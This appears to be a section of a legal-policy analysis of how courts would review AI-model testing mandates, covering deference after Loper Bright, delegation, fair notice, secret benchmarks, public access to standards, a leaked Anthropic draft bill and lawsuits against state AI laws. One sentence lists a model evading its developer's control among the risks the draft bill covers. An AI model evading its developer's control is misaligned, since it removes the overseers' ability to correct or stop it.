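For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's reading, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it. An AI regulator that changes its reading with each generation of models would have trouble earning that extra weight.

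A court would therefore give limited weight to the regulator's interpretation of "solved" in the named-test statute. If the same word appeared in the regulator's own regulation, a court might still defer to that interpretation. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) but didn't abolish it.

Numerical standards can be ambiguous too. "A 95% chance of revealing any task" could mean 95% for each task separately, which takes 59 attempts per task. It could also mean a 95% chance of revealing every such task at once. If all forty tasks are ones that the model solves 5% of the time, the test must satisfy

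(1 − 0.95ⁿ)⁴⁰ ≥ 0.95

which takes 130 attempts per task. A judge would choose between 59 and 130 by reading the statute, probably with no training in statistics.

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court noted that the APA still requires courts to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, and that a statute can itself give an agency discretion. Congress can do so expressly, as in a wage law whose terms apply "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary", or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. If a clause let the regulator define "solved" by regulation, courts would probably review the dispute over the seven break-ins this way instead of deciding the word's meaning themselves.

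It isn't always clear which kind of review applies. In the 1940s the Supreme Court deferred to an agency's conclusion that a railroad was not a coal "producer", because the answer depended so heavily on the facts, but in similar cases it decided for itself. Lawyers could likewise dispute whether a court should defer to an agency on whether a model "can break into ordinary company networks". The Congressional Research Service (2024) considered it unclear how courts, Congress and agencies would respond to *Loper Bright*, and expected the largest effects in the lower courts.

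### Limits on handing over the choice

The developer could also argue that Congress may not let an agency choose the test. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that delegates decisions must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This argument rarely works. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court counted only two cases in which a statute lacked one, both from 1935.

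That case concerned a program under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute sets no rate or cap and requires the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount. The challengers wanted a numerical limit, but the Court replied that a cap of $5 trillion would meet that demand without limiting anything. It read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC must raise enough to fund the program but no more than the program needs.

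The ruling especially helps a statute that requires updates. Congress had defined the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the FCC should revise as technology advances, within criteria such as affordability and wide use. The Court found this almost unavoidable, because a statute guaranteeing every home a landline would have become obsolete long ago. By the same reasoning, Congress could require a regulator to keep its test capable of detecting a stated danger. An instruction to test models "as the Secretary sees fit", with no criteria, would be legally riskier.

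The challengers also objected that the FCC relied on a private company to estimate how much money the program needed. According to SCOTUSblog, the appeals court had agreed that this gave government power to a private body. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* reports that the Supreme Court disagreed because the FCC had kept every decision for itself and used the company only for non-binding advice. FDLI, a food and drug law institute, notes that the company is subordinate to the FCC, which has a say in appointments.

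By that reasoning, licensed verifiers under the July FRONTIER Act look fairly safe from legal challenge, because an unfavorable verdict alone doesn't block a model. A statute that automatically blocked any model that Birch failed would be more vulnerable, because no official would make the decision. A statute that required tests to follow the latest edition of a private standard, whatever its committee put in it, would also be more vulnerable.

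### Fair notice and classified evidence

The government may not punish a company for breaking a rule that gave no fair warning of what it required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against two television networks for brief swearing and nudity, because the agency had tightened its policy after the broadcasts.

A fine for inadequate testing would raise this problem if the statute required only "appropriate" tests and the regulator announced afterward that "appropriate" meant 59 attempts. Naming the test in the law avoids the problem, and publishing a numerical standard mostly avoids it. The argument is weaker against an order blocking a release, since the order prevents future conduct rather than punishing past conduct. EU courts apply a related principle of legal certainty, which a developer might invoke if the Commission fined it for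 falling behind a state of the art that nobody had written down.

A secret test need not violate fair notice, because a developer can know what the test covers and which score is too high without seeing the tasks. The developer would have more trouble challenging the result. Cement makers won their 1973 case partly because the EPA had disclosed its test details too late, but courts treat classified evidence differently. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not the classified evidence. A developer blocked over a classified benchmark might learn little more than its score, while a judge read the rest in private.

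### Reading a privately written standard

When a law relies on a private body's standard, companies bound by the law may have to buy a copy, and the public may not be able to read it. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* in March 2024. Two nonprofits had asked the Commission for four harmonized standards. Three concerned toy safety, and the fourth prescribed a way to simulate wear on coated objects before testing them for nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright and income.

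The judges ruled that harmonized standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed those commercial interests. The ruling supports a right to obtain the standards, but it doesn't clearly allow anyone to republish them, because the judges did not decide whether copyright covers them.

American courts have addressed public access to legal texts through copyright law. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2002 that a man could post a model building code online as the law of two Texas towns that had adopted it. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't claim copyright in the official notes to its statutes, but its reasoning covers only what legislators and judges write in their official roles. In 2023 an appeals court in Washington allowed Public.Resource.Org to post private technical standards that federal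 regulations had incorporated, because noncommercial posting was fair use. Federal agencies must also ensure that material they incorporate is "reasonably available", but it doesn't have to be free.

Public access to the law conflicts with keeping test tasks secret. If a harmonized standard for AI contained the forty networks, anyone could ask the Commission for them, and developers could train on the answers. The Commission could try to withhold them under the public security exception, which the public interest in disclosure can't override. A simpler solution would be to put the procedure and scoring rules in the standard and keep the tasks elsewhere, so that the public could read what the law requires without seeing the answers.

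### Anthropic's draft bill

All three imaginary statutes let the regulator act before any court review. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before it could block anything. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale California's law calls catastrophic. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) lists the permitted sources of that risk as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's control.

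According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. Suppose the department's experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 3% and the developer's put it at 0.01%. Under ordinary APA review, the department could win by showing that its estimate was reasonable. Under the draft, the judge would have to work out who was right. The evidence would come from practice networks, and nobody knows how to convert it into a probability. Even if the 3% estimate were correct, the catastrophe might not count as imminent.

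The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also gives the department no power to set standards for evaluators, who would only have to register. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

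*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the role of the courts. Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that a court should be able to act quickly, as it can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He accepted that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that a frontier model could do irreversible damage, so the government should be able to block first and argue later. He also noted that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard of the case.

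Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. In June, the Commerce Department ordered it to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. The government had also designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a court temporarily stopped those sanctions, according to EFF, a civil liberties group that considers them retaliation. But the draft goes further than this concern requires. A bill could let the department block a model for a few days and then require the department to justify the block in court. That would protect the developer without making the government win a technical argument while the danger grew.

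### Suits against state AI laws

No lawsuit against the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois appears to have become public by early December 2026. In March, Axios' *AI+ Government* predicted that the California and New York laws would be early targets of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. The Justice Department has a litigation task force for that campaign. The cases so far concern other laws, and xAI has brought two of them.

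One lawsuit challenges a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The other lawsuit challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. xAI argues that the ban restricts speech based on its content and covers too much lawful speech, and the Justice Department supports the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). In September, the judge declined to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on the case-tracking site AI Challenge Watch. xAI has appealed.

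A challenger to SB 53 could also argue that it compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. States have more freedom to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product. "The model broke into sixteen of forty networks" looks like such a fact, while an explanation of how a company thinks about catastrophic risk looks more like an opinion. A law that names a test may therefore be safer from this challenge than one that requires developers to describe their own approach, though no court has yet decided this for frontier AI.

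### Whether a fixed method means fewer lawsuits

Supporters of fixed methods often expect them to reduce litigation, and they are partly right. Under the named-test statute, the developer can't call experts to argue that 59 attempts are better than ten or that tests on practice networks are weak evidence about real ones. A case about the wording of an annex should also be quicker and cheaper than one about whether a test was adequate.

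But under a fixed method, the parties have more to gain from disputing the statute's wording. Within four years, the Supreme Court heard two cases about the meaning of "sampling" in Congress's ban on census sampling. An AI statute would contain many more such words, including "attempt", "run", "tool" and "model". If the developer released a slightly altered version after the block, a court might have to decide whether it was the same model. An outdated test would also give developers and safety groups a reason to look for readings that Congress never intended, because they couldn't get a better test any other way.

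Frontier AI can end up in court even without a statute. On November 12, advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Mandatory updates would keep a fixed method from becoming outdated, but each update would be a new decision that companies could challenge in court. The Supreme Court's ruling in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) would require the regulator to acknowledge each change and give good reasons for it, but not to prove that the new test was better than the old one. Since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a company can usually sue within six years of when a regulation first harms it, even if the regulation is much older. Congress can set a shorter deadline, such as the 60 days companies have to challenge many air-pollution rules.

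If a test were updated every year, a lawsuit against one version could be dismissed before the court ruled on it, because such cases often take more than a year and courts usually dismiss a challenge to a rule that no longer applies. But a developer might gain from suing even if it expected to lose. If the court suspended the new test during the case, the old one would normally stay in force, and the developer could release a model that passed the old test but would fail the new one.
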